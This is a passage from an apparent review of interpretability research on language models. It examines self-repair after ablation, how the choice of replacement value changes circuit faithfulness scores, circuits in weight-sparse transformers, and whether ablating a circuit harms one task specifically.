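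The fits also use averages over hundreds of prompts. If a component switched on abruptly, but at a different dose on each prompt, its average response would still rise gradually, so a nearly straight average response is weaker evidence against abrupt switching than it looks.

The weights alone partly predict how strongly a direction will respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the core's output vector with each later direction's input weights, and scored the match against 2,000 random components in the same layer. The rank correlation between this score and the size of the slope ranged from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma and Qwen. The score can't predict whether a direction opposes or reinforces the core. It also correlates about as well with the direction's contribution in the ordinary run, so it may reflect how much the direction matters in general.

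### Released opposition or a backup that switches on

Two very different mechanisms can produce the same change when an experimenter removes the core's signal, as these invented figures show:

| Dose of the core | Fixed opposition | Backup that switches on below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Both contributions rise by 0.4. The mechanisms differ in what the component does before the ablation and in how it responds to partial damage.

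The strongest responders in the true-or-false task look like the first column. They oppose the verdict in the undamaged model, and their opposition shrinks steadily as the core's signal weakens. Similar opposition exists in these models before instruction tuning. In Gemma, all 11 directions that opposed the verdict in both versions also responded to the swap in both.

LayerNorm explains little of this. Its rescaling multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't change a contribution's sign, yet one Qwen neuron went from −2.86 to 4.08 at the most extreme dose. In the strongest examples from three models, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change, whereas Rushing and Nanda estimated perhaps 30% for ablated heads. The low figure applies only to swaps, which don't necessarily shorten the residual stream as ablation usually does. At high doses, the stream in Qwen grew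 longer on true statements.

Ahmad and colleagues then tested GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, where researchers had first found backup heads. They used two name-movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, as the core and swapped the two names to make the partner prompt. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, so they can respond. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Two had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The last, head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight once the researchers also held head 10.7 at its value from the partner prompt.

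Head 10.7, already known for copy suppression, dominates this result, with a slope of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. Across the ten heads, the size of the slope correlated with how well the core's output matched a head's query weights (0.82), but not with how well it matched the key or value weights. This agrees with the earlier account of head 10.7, in which the name-movers' prediction determines where the head attends.

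A component with a negative slope can still support the right verdict. One direction in an attention head of Mistral's layer 22 has an own term of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08. It supports the right verdict by 0.22 in the ordinary run and by 0.30 once the core is neutral. It would count as a counterweight in the paper's terms, but it behaves like a backup that is always partly on. The law therefore fits gradual takeover and released opposition equally well, and the two differ only in whether the component was helping or harming the answer before the core was made neutral.

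Most of the evidence for backups comes from GPT-2 small. As a group, the eight labelled backup heads were already supporting the answer before Gong and colleagues zeroed the name-movers, and their contribution then roughly tripled. The increase therefore can't come only from heads ceasing to oppose the answer, because that would only bring their contribution up to zero. Zeroing may have pushed the name-movers past the neutral dose, where opposing heads would start to support the answer. But Wang and colleagues had found the backups with mean ablation, whose median dose was close to 0 for both heads in the core. The backups' contribution also grew steadily as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name-movers, which suggests a gradual response more than a sudden switch. When they froze LayerNorm, about 80% of the growth in the backups' ablation effects remained.

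In the same model, an ablation can make some components oppose the answer less and others support it more. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative name-movers. Other heads had no large negative effect in the ordinary run but began to support the answer after the ablation, through what they considered a different mechanism.

In the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues tested whether backup heads respond directly to the heads they replace. They subtracted the name-retrieving heads' output from what selected later heads read, while every other part of the model still received it. Copy-suppression heads then suppressed the answer less, as expected if they are directly coupled to the name-retrieving heads. The backup heads, which had contributed more after a full ablation, hardly changed or contributed slightly less, so they seem to respond to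 some wider change in the model. That change could still reach them through a fixed chain of couplings, but comparing their input weights with the ablated heads' output would not reveal it.

Ahmad and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out a component that is almost uncoupled from the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. Their search could easily have missed one, since they studied one task at one token position and chose directions for their readable labels. Their evidence therefore doesn't establish that self-repair has a single explanation. Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism unlikely, partly because the neurons that responded most differed between prompts. A fixed slope could explain why the amount of repair varies between prompts, since the dose also varies, but Ahmad and colleagues' experiment doesn't test whether the same slopes hold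 across different kinds of text.

An experiment to separate the two readings would lower the dose of the core's signal in small steps from 1 to 0, stopping there because a negative dose would insert false evidence. It would track every later component separately on each prompt, including the backup heads that conditional co-ablation picks out. If compensation is a fixed coupling, the slope near a dose of 1 should predict the response at 0, and the sign of the component's contribution in the ordinary run would show whether it was opposing the answer or already supporting it. A backup that switches on would have no contribution and no slope near 1, and would start contributing only below some lower dose. Holding the component at its ordinary output while the core is at 0 would show whether its response protects the answer. Gupta and colleagues also held backup heads at their ordinary outputs,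 but they did not trace each head's response through a series of small doses.

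## Keeping a few components and removing the rest

Most of the experiments so far removed a few components from a working model. If the behaviour disappears, the model needs those components, but they may not be able to produce the behaviour by themselves. To test whether they can, an experimenter keeps the components of a proposed circuit C and ablates everything else:

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for every component a outside C

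Here M(x) is the intact model's output on prompt x, and ã is the replacement value for component a. If F(x) stays close to M(x), the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues used this kind of test to measure the faithfulness of their 26 heads, which scored 87%.

Whether a circuit is sufficient depends on what else the experimenter leaves in place. Wang and colleagues kept every MLP block and the average output of every attention head outside the circuit. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* warns that simply pruning everything outside a known circuit gives "disastrous results".

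Removing most of a model also disturbs it far more than removing one head. When an experimenter keeps only 26 of 144 heads, nearly every input inside the model changes. A kept head may stop working because the heads that normally determine where it attends are gone, so even a correct circuit can fail.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found signs of this strain by tracing which components feed a prediction and keeping larger and larger parts of that network. In Llama-3.2-1B, keeping 154 or 282 components preserved 12% of predictions, keeping 588 preserved none, and keeping 1,724 preserved 38%. Oskin argues that each kept set puts the model in a different abnormal state, and that how abnormal the state is depends little on whether the set is the right one.

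### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices behind any such test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy information in an ordinary run or restore it in a run on an altered prompt
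- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

A node is a component, and an edge is the connection through which one component receives another's output. Ablating a node changes the input to every later component that receives its output, while ablating an edge changes the input to only one of them. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a diagram of nodes and edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Their test therefore left intact some connections that the diagram omits, such as the direct ones from the previous-token heads to the name-movers.

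When Miller and colleagues ablated the missing edges as well, the score rose from 87% to about 150%, meaning the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model does. A perfect match would score 100%, so this result is worse than the original, although the edge test follows the diagram more closely. Using resampled values instead of means lowered the score, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Ablating at every token position, instead of following the positions in the diagram, also lowered the score.

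The way of averaging matters as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that an experimenter measures the logit difference on two prompts:

| | Whole model | Circuit alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Prompt 2 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 140% |

Wang and colleagues divided one average by the other, which here gives 3/3, or 100%. Averaging the two shares instead gives 140%. The second calculation also gave a substantially higher score on the real prompts. A circuit can match the model on average without matching it on either prompt, as it does in this example. The shares that Miller and colleagues measured varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

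Miller and colleagues' second case is a circuit in a four-layer attention-only model that fills in the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. When the researchers who found the circuit resampled the nodes outside it, it gave the right name on 58% of prompts, against 56% for the whole model. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the circuit looked much worse than this with resampled values and better with means. Restricting the circuit to the token positions in the published diagram lowered its score sharply, the opposite of the effect on the name circuit. They infer that the heads contribute significantly at positions the diagram leaves out.

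A third circuit, from Pythia-2.8B, identifies whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With resampled values, both the circuit and a fully ablated model were right 0% of the time. The replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they supplied a specific wrong answer. With mean values, even the fully ablated model was right about 33% of the time, which is the rate for guessing among three sports. The score from keeping only a circuit is therefore hard to interpret without the score from ablating everything.

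### Whether the question settles the method

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. In their clearest example, researchers compiled a tiny transformer from a program instead of training it, so its correct circuit should be known. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One edge carries only the position of each token. Token positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves this information unchanged and the edge looks unnecessary, but the edge becomes essential under zeroing, which destroys the information.

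Earlier work had used this model to test three automatic methods for finding circuits, and all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. The methods relied on resampling, but their results were compared with a list of the edges that the model needs under zeroing. Miller and colleagues replaced that list with the edges needed under resampling and made all three methods score edges, after which each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

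One reply is that a clearly stated question determines the right ablation. A researcher who wants to know which components could produce a behaviour from scratch should zero the rest. If the question is which components choose the name, given that a name comes next, the other components should be replaced with their means over prompts that all call for a name. Miller and colleagues largely agree, and give nearly the same two examples. The question must also specify the reference set, because using means over ordinary web text would remove most of the information that a name comes next.

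This helps more in choosing between zeros and task means than between means and resampled values. Means and resampled values both keep what the task's prompts have in common, but a mean tends to leave the model undecided, while a resampled value can push it towards a particular wrong answer. In the sports task, that difference alone accounts for the gap between 33% and 0%, and the question of which components recall the sport doesn't determine which background is fairer.

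### Contributions with opposite signs

Oskin worked with much smaller parts than heads. Oskin trained the main model from scratch with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Each component is either one MLP neuron or one attention channel, which is one of the 64 numbers in a head's result vector. The model has 46,080 components in all. Counts of attention channels depend on the axes of the result vector, which are arbitrary.

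Each component adds a positive or negative amount to the logit of the predicted token. To say how many components carry 90% of a prediction, one first has to decide what the total is. Suppose three components contribute 4, 3 and 2, a hundred others contribute 0.2 each, and another hundred contribute −0.2 each:

| What counts as the total | Total | Components needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Net sum | 9 | 3 |
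| Positive contributions only | 29 | 89 |
| Absolute values | 49 | 179 |

In Oskin's main model, the same three calculations give medians of 53, 11,974 and 23,971 components. They differ so much because most contributions cancel. Across 18 models, the negative contributions totaled a median of seven times the net sum, and in the main model twenty times. The positive total is larger still, because the net sum is positive.

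Oskin uses the net sum, arguing that the negative contributions are not a circuit working against the answer. In pairs of similar contexts with different winning tokens, the losing token received about the same balance of negative and positive contributions as other plausible tokens. Thousands of components push every token down a little in every context. The figure of 53 still depends on the choice to use the net sum, because the contributions cancel only while all of them are present. Oskin therefore checked the figure with two kinds of ablation.

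| What is counted | How Oskin found it | Median number |
|---|---|---|
| Components that carry 90% of the net sum | Adding up contributions, with no ablation | 53 |
| Components whose joint removal changes the prediction | Removing the largest contributors, one more each time, until the token changes | 13 |
| Components that are enough by themselves | Searching for a small set while zeroing all others at that position | 8 |

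The second test shows that removing all thirteen components together changes the prediction, not that each one is indispensable, so a set of eight can still be enough. In that test, the rest of the model still runs and compensates for about half of the lost logit, so more components must be removed to change the answer. The third test also removes the components that support competing tokens, so the eight don't have to outweigh them.

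The search for the eight works in three steps:

1. Keep the components whose joint removal changed the prediction, and zero every other neuron and attention channel at that token position.
2. If the model no longer gives the same token, find the kept component whose contribution has fallen most, and restore the components that feed it. Repeat until the token returns.
3. Discard every kept component that the prediction can do without.

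Oskin left out the 12% of sampled predictions for which the token's embedding alone produced the right answer. On the 115 predictions where the search succeeded, keeping eight randomly chosen components never reproduced the token, and keeping the eight largest contributors did so 7% of the time. The median size of a sufficient set ranged from 2 to 16 components across twelve models trained by other people, with up to 7 billion parameters.

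These sets are less self-contained than they appear from the numbers. Components are removed at only one token position, so the kept attention channels still read normal values from the rest of the text. The sets are also not unique. When Oskin started the search from random components, a fifth of the resulting sets shared no components with the original ones, as expected if several groups can each supply the answer. The random control is also weak, because nobody searched among random sets for one that worked. A stronger control would search equally hard for eight components that produce some wrong token.

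### Why zeroing flatters a circuit

Before any search for a sufficient set, Oskin also compared replacement values on the components that the accounting had identified. The choice of value made little difference when Oskin removed these components, but a large difference when Oskin kept them and replaced everything else.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit removed: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
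| Only the circuit kept: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes negative contributions, so the predicted token can have a higher logit than in the intact model. Suppose, for example, that the kept components add 6 to the logit, while the others subtract 5 on every prompt and add 3 on this particular prompt. The logit is then 4 in the intact model and 6 after the others are zeroed.

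| | Kept components | Opposition from the rest | Support from the rest | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 6 | −5 | 3 | 4 |
| Rest set to zero | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Rest set to its mean | 6 | −5 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing the removed components' outputs with their means keeps the constant opposition but loses the specific support. This is probably close to what happens in the real model, where Oskin found that much of the opposition is constant for each component. Resampling the outputs from another prompt also keeps the opposition, and may add support for whatever word suited that prompt.

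The search that found the sets of eight replaced removed components with zeros, which could be why the sets are so small. To check this, Oskin replaced each layer's missing output with a prediction from a fixed linear map of the layer's input. A related search then needed a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when using zeros. Small sets therefore don't depend on using zeros. But this test is gentler than using a mean or a resampled value, because the map's prediction varies with the prompt and can pass on information that those would remove.

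Zeroing can even make irrelevant heads look better than relevant ones. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that Llama-3.2-3B uses to judge whether a text in Indonesian or one of four related languages is positive, negative or neutral. They selected about 52 of the model's 672 heads and compared them with an equal number whose estimated relevance was close to zero. With mean ablation on Indonesian text, the model retained 73% of its accuracy when it kept only the selected heads, and 38% when it kept only the near-irrelevant ones.

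With zeros, averaged over the five languages, the order reversed:

| Heads | Accuracy retained when only these are kept | Accuracy lost when these are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected circuit | 63.95% | 16.04% |
| Near-irrelevant heads | 69.90% | 5.59% |

The removal test still separated the two groups correctly, and Nur'aini and colleagues treat it as the more informative of the two tests when components are zeroed. Guessing also inflates the retained accuracy. With three equally common labels, a model that has lost all information about the text is still right a third of the time. If it was originally right on two thirds of texts, it would retain half its accuracy by guessing.

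### Models trained to have small circuits

In an ordinary model, most neurons connect to most of the residual stream, so even a simple behaviour may involve many of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the training so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

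They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while holding the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced each removed node's value with its mean over the training data. A node here is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single coordinate of the residual stream at the point where a block reads or writes it, and an edge is one nonzero weight. Even one neuron that reads from one coordinate and writes to another counts as three nodes and two edges, so these sizes can't be compared directly with counts of heads or with Oskin's counts.

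The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. When Gao and colleagues instead ablated only the circuit, performance was severely damaged.

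The evidence for another circuit does not depend on a replacement value. This circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If that account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The unablated model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. If the total number of parameters is fixed, removing more weights shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce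 frontier models.

Sparse training also seems to make individual weights easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. This supports the training method, but it doesn't show that a circuit cut out of such a model works the same way on its own as it did inside the full model.

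### When the search finds a circuit that was not there

Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is a weaker standard than causal scrubbing. In early tests, their circuits performed much worse when the removed nodes were given values drawn at random from the training data instead of their means. They preferred means to matched prompts because a search with matched prompts misses nodes that carry information the two prompts share. In one task, the model has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the search leaves out the nodes that carry the name.

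*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on models trained on short stories, reproduced the main result on most tasks but found that the search can produce a circuit even for a nonsense task. In one of the ordinary tasks, the model continues a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, and a circuit of about 10 nodes was enough. The experimenter then ran the search with "is" as the right answer after male names and "when" after female names, and a circuit of about 30 nodes achieved more than 95% accuracy. There is no reason for the intact model to contain a mechanism for this task, so the search must have assembled one from parts that normally do something else.

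Even circuits for real tasks could work differently from the model they came from. One attention head attended to the name in the whole model but equally to every word in the circuit, which succeeded only because the values it kept were close to zero everywhere except at names. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The experimenter searched for circuits using only prompts where the two people differed in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the whole model gave the right word an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero.

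LayerNorm contributes to the problem because its rescaling can amplify a weak push towards the right word from the few remaining nodes into a confident answer. When the experimenter fixed the numbers LayerNorm divides by at their values from the ordinary run, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, though they did not always generalise better.

The replication mostly set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their means, so its criticism applies less directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. With means, the circuit for "he" and "she" needed around 100 nodes. The replication's author now suspects that those larger circuits were more faithful.

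A comment on the replication describes how such a search can go wrong with either kind of replacement. In a large network, the search can remove a set of nodes whose effects cancel, leaving the desired answer. The comment suggests ablating varying subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary that tries to break the circuit. A circuit that works only when one exact combination of nodes is missing would fail this test.

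## Six tasks in five models: is the damage specific?

Removing a component can destroy a behaviour because the component produces that behaviour, or because the model needs the component for nearly everything. Testing several behaviours helps tell these cases apart, but even if removing a component damages only one behaviour, the component may not produce it. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Other researchers had reconstructed the chip's connections from microscope photographs, so a simulation of it can run the original games.

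Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors kept all three games from starting, while disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one.

The chip's designers built no transistors specifically for Donkey Kong, though someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that they had. The transistors form general-purpose parts such as registers, which hold numbers, and adders, which sum them. A game is a program in memory that uses these parts in its own order and on its own numbers. Suppose one transistor passes on the carry between two binary digits. Without it, a game that needs this carry while starting up will fail, and other games will start normally. The result depends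 on which sums each game does, and we learn nothing about carrying from it.

The results also depended on how the test was done. Jonas and Kording "removed" a transistor by forcing it permanently on, so a game that needed that transistor only in the on state would have run as usual. Forcing the transistors off might have identified a different set. The test ended when the first frame appeared, so it missed any transistor a game needs only later. Jonas and Kording suggest that removals would be more informative if the processor repeated a single mathematical operation, because a failure would then point to that operation.

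Damaging larger parts can give more sensible results. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with a faulty display have damage to the video card. The video card does produce the picture, so linking it to the display is correct, but this doesn't explain how the card works.

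### Measuring necessity and specificity

Li and Subramani looked for the same problem in language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with about 3 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- the name task with Mary and John
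- answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage (CopyColors)
- answering easy science exam questions (ARC Easy)
- answering harder ones (ARC Challenge)

For each model and task, they found a circuit and tested it as follows:

1. Score every component on each of 1,000 prompts, using a gradient-based estimate of its effect on the answer.
2. Keep the top 10% of components for each prompt.
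3. Put a component in the task's circuit if it is in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.
4. Zero the whole circuit and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts.
5. Repeat step 4 with a control, a random set drawn from outside the circuit and matched to it in the number and type of components.

They did all this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with single MLP neurons. They also used two scoring methods. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the ordinary prompt and an altered one with a different answer. RelP uses a modified gradient that treats attention patterns and the normalising divisor as fixed.

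The control shows how much harm comes from removing that many components of any sort. Necessity is the further harm done by removing the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy with control zeroed − accuracy with circuit zeroed) / accuracy of the intact model

Specificity requires a comparison with other circuits. Let Δ(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A, in percentage points, when the experimenter zeroes the circuit for task B. Then

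specificity gap for A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the five other tasks B

Suppose a model gets 90% of additions right, and that this falls to 70% after zeroing a random control, to 20% after zeroing the addition circuit, and to 22% on average after zeroing the other tasks' circuits. The addition circuit's necessity looks high, at (70 − 20)/90 = 0.56. But its specificity gap is only 2 points, because zeroing it lowers accuracy by 70 points and zeroing another task's circuit lowers it by 68 on average.

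### Large components, neurons and learned features

The table gives averages over the five models and six tasks, except for reuse, which is a median. Reuse is the share of a single prompt's top components that also belong to the task's circuit.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse across prompts | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
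| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent from prompt to prompt, but zeroing another task's circuit harms a task about as much as zeroing its own. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but most of the neurons that matter on one prompt don't matter on another. Ablating with means instead of zeros hardly changes this contrast.

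The large-component circuits lack specificity partly because they overlap. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56, which means that on average, 56% of the components found in at least one of the two circuits are in both. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits share 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to whatever the task is about, such as the digits in an addition or the names in the sentence about Mary and John.

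Ablating these circuits also removes a large part of the model. In all five models, every EAP-IG circuit contains more than half of the MLP blocks, and Llama-3.2-3B's addition circuit contains all 28. No control drawn from outside such a circuit can contain as many MLP blocks, so some of the measured necessity may come from removing more of them than the control does. A model without most of its MLP blocks may also fail at every task, in which case the specificity gap would be close to zero even if each circuit contained some specialised parts.

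Li and Subramani partly addressed the second difficulty by separating the shared components from the rest. They kept only components that were in the top 10% on every prompt, then compared the circuits in pairs. Zeroing the components that two tasks shared did the most damage on every task except addition. Zeroing the components that belonged to only one of the two tasks usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, since zeroing its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

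The neuron results are harder to explain by the amount removed alone. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for ARC Challenge has only about 170 of the model's 239,616 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits have about 2,600 on average. Yet removing the small circuit harms ARC Challenge more than removing the larger ones does. The CopyColors circuit is larger than the others, with about 6,900 neurons against an average of 1,200, so some of that task's specificity gap, which is not corrected for circuit size, may simply reflect how many neurons were removed.

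On the name task, zeroing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. These circuits contain no attention heads, although GPT-2 small is known to rely heavily on heads for this task. The rule for building circuits also affects the result, as an experiment with learned features in Gemma 2 2B shows. Zeroing the 256 features that mattered on at least half of the name prompts had no effect on accuracy, but zeroing the top 10% of features for each prompt lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A circuit built only from features the prompts share can therefore omit those that produce the answer.

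Otherwise, learned features behaved much like neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the average specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. Reuse was somewhat higher for features (17.3%) than for neurons (9.4%), mostly because of addition. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, so features give a more compact description of the same damage, but they do not solve the consistency problem.

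### Five heads that matter for arithmetic

Bair and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about attention heads. Both studies tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Zeroing five heads in this model lowered accuracy by 41 points on school mathematics problems and 54 points on simple arithmetic, but lowered the average score on four general tests by only 1.3 points. In the same model, Li and Subramani found a specificity gap of 0.2 points for EAP-IG circuits and 1.1 points for RelP circuits.

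Other evidence links some of these heads to arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads account for most of the damage, and Nikankin and colleagues had already found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Zeroing five random heads in that model lowered the score on school mathematics by about 6% and hardly changed the score on simple arithmetic. This control is less strict than the one Gong and colleagues used for the name-movers, because it matches the number of heads but not their depth or the size of their outputs.

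However, Bair and colleagues excluded a few heads that matter for many tasks, which they call universal heads, before choosing the five. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing one such head in the second layer lowered mathematics scores by 81 points, programming by 63 and general tests by 38. If the search had kept this head in its sets for both mathematics and programming, zeroing either set would have ruined both skills, and the specificity gap would probably have been small.

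The way the model fails can reveal this kind of general damage. Without that head, the model answered every problem in one programming test with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime. A score of zero on the test would not have shown whether the damage was general or the model had lost a specific programming skill.

The choice of comparison tasks matters as well. In the 3-billion-parameter model, zeroing a single head in the first layer lowered accuracy by 41 points on questions about hazardous biology and by 37 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but by only 1 on school mathematics. Without the MMLU result, the head might have seemed specific to hazardous biology. Bair and colleagues suggest that it handles the format of the questions.

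### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long faced the problem of deciding whether damage is specific. If a patient can no longer do arithmetic but can still translate, arithmetic may depend on a separate part of the brain, or it may simply be the harder task and suffer first from any damage. A double dissociation rules out the simplest version of the second explanation. It requires two injuries with opposite effects, as in these invented accuracy figures for a language model:

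| | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 90% |
| Heads A removed | 40% | 88% |
| Heads B removed | 89% | 45% |

Removing heads B harms translation but spares arithmetic, so arithmetic being more fragile can't alone explain the results. The first two rows by themselves would not rule out that explanation. It needs ruling out because random damage to Llama 3.1 8B harmed school mathematics more than it harmed any of the general tests.

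The specificity gap compares entries within a column, to test whether removing heads A harms arithmetic more than removing heads B does. Comparing entries along a row tests whether removing heads A harms arithmetic more than translation. Bair and colleagues mainly compared along rows. Their detailed results include general test scores after removing the mathematics heads and after removing the programming heads, but not programming scores without the mathematics heads or mathematics scores without the programming heads. The results therefore don't establish a double dissociation between mathematics and programming, though the random control makes it less likely that mathematics is merely fragile.

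Even a double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate modules. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would make a perfect double dissociation, but the chip has no module for either game. Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage to a neural network can also produce a double dissociation without separate modules, as *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) points out. A double dissociation is still useful evidence, but to argue for modules, researchers also need to explain what the removed parts compute, for example by showing that they attend to the two numbers in a sum.

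### Comparing errors with human aphasias

Roll and colleagues damaged five language models, each with about 1 billion parameters, and compared the kinds of errors they made with those of people with aphasia, a language impairment that brain damage can cause. They zeroed between a quarter and all of the entries in one weight matrix at a time. Another language model then checked the damaged models' answers for symptoms such as unclear meaning, invented words and repetition.

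Damage to attention and damage to MLP blocks led to slightly different errors. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after attention damage and in 59.4% after MLP damage. MLP damage more often made answers vague, short or irrelevant, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word forms. The distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the experimenters zeroed the whole matrix. The difference persisted in several checks, including one with a different scoring model, but it is far too small to identify the damaged part from a single answer.

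The resemblance to human patients was limited. The damaged models repeated themselves in 43.4% of answers, against 10.9% of the human texts, and showed word-finding difficulty in 0.3%, against 22.2%. Always choosing the most likely next token can encourage repetition, so some of the difference in repetition comes from how the models generated text. In people, certain symptoms also tend to occur together. In a smaller set of texts that clinicians labelled, 50 of 306 human samples matched a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model samples did.

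Roll and colleagues found some specificity even with large components, but only between broad kinds of error. This is compatible with Li and Subramani's results, because two ablations can lower accuracy on a task by the same amount and still cause different mistakes.

### Size of component, choice of task or search method

Both studies found that arithmetic depends on parts that other tasks need much less, so the choice of task explains some of the disagreement about heads. Among Li and Subramani's tasks, though, only addition showed this pattern. The two ARC tasks are so similar that their circuits should overlap. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on logical expressions was too close to guessing for any ablation to reduce it much. Four of the six tasks also have fixed answer formats that a shared component could handle. Tasks that differed in both subject and format would give a fairer test.

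Changing the scoring method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task and model, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks found by EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. For neurons, the overlap between methods was 0.16. Either method may still find parts that the model needs, but neither list can be treated as the definitive circuit for a task.

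Excluding general-purpose parts before the test makes specificity more likely. Bair and colleagues did this. So did Deng, Hu and colleagues in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested groups of learned features in Gemma 2 2B. They discarded every feature active on more than 1% of tokens, then grouped the remaining features that became active together. The intact model answered all of their prompts correctly. The table gives its accuracy after they zeroed groups linked to each task, excluding prompts that asked for the same item as the zeroed group.

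| Groups zeroed | Facts about countries | Translating words | Changing verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translating words | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Changing verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The groups for countries and translation were fairly specific, but removing the groups for verbs harmed all three tasks. So neither filtering out common features nor using small components guarantees specificity.

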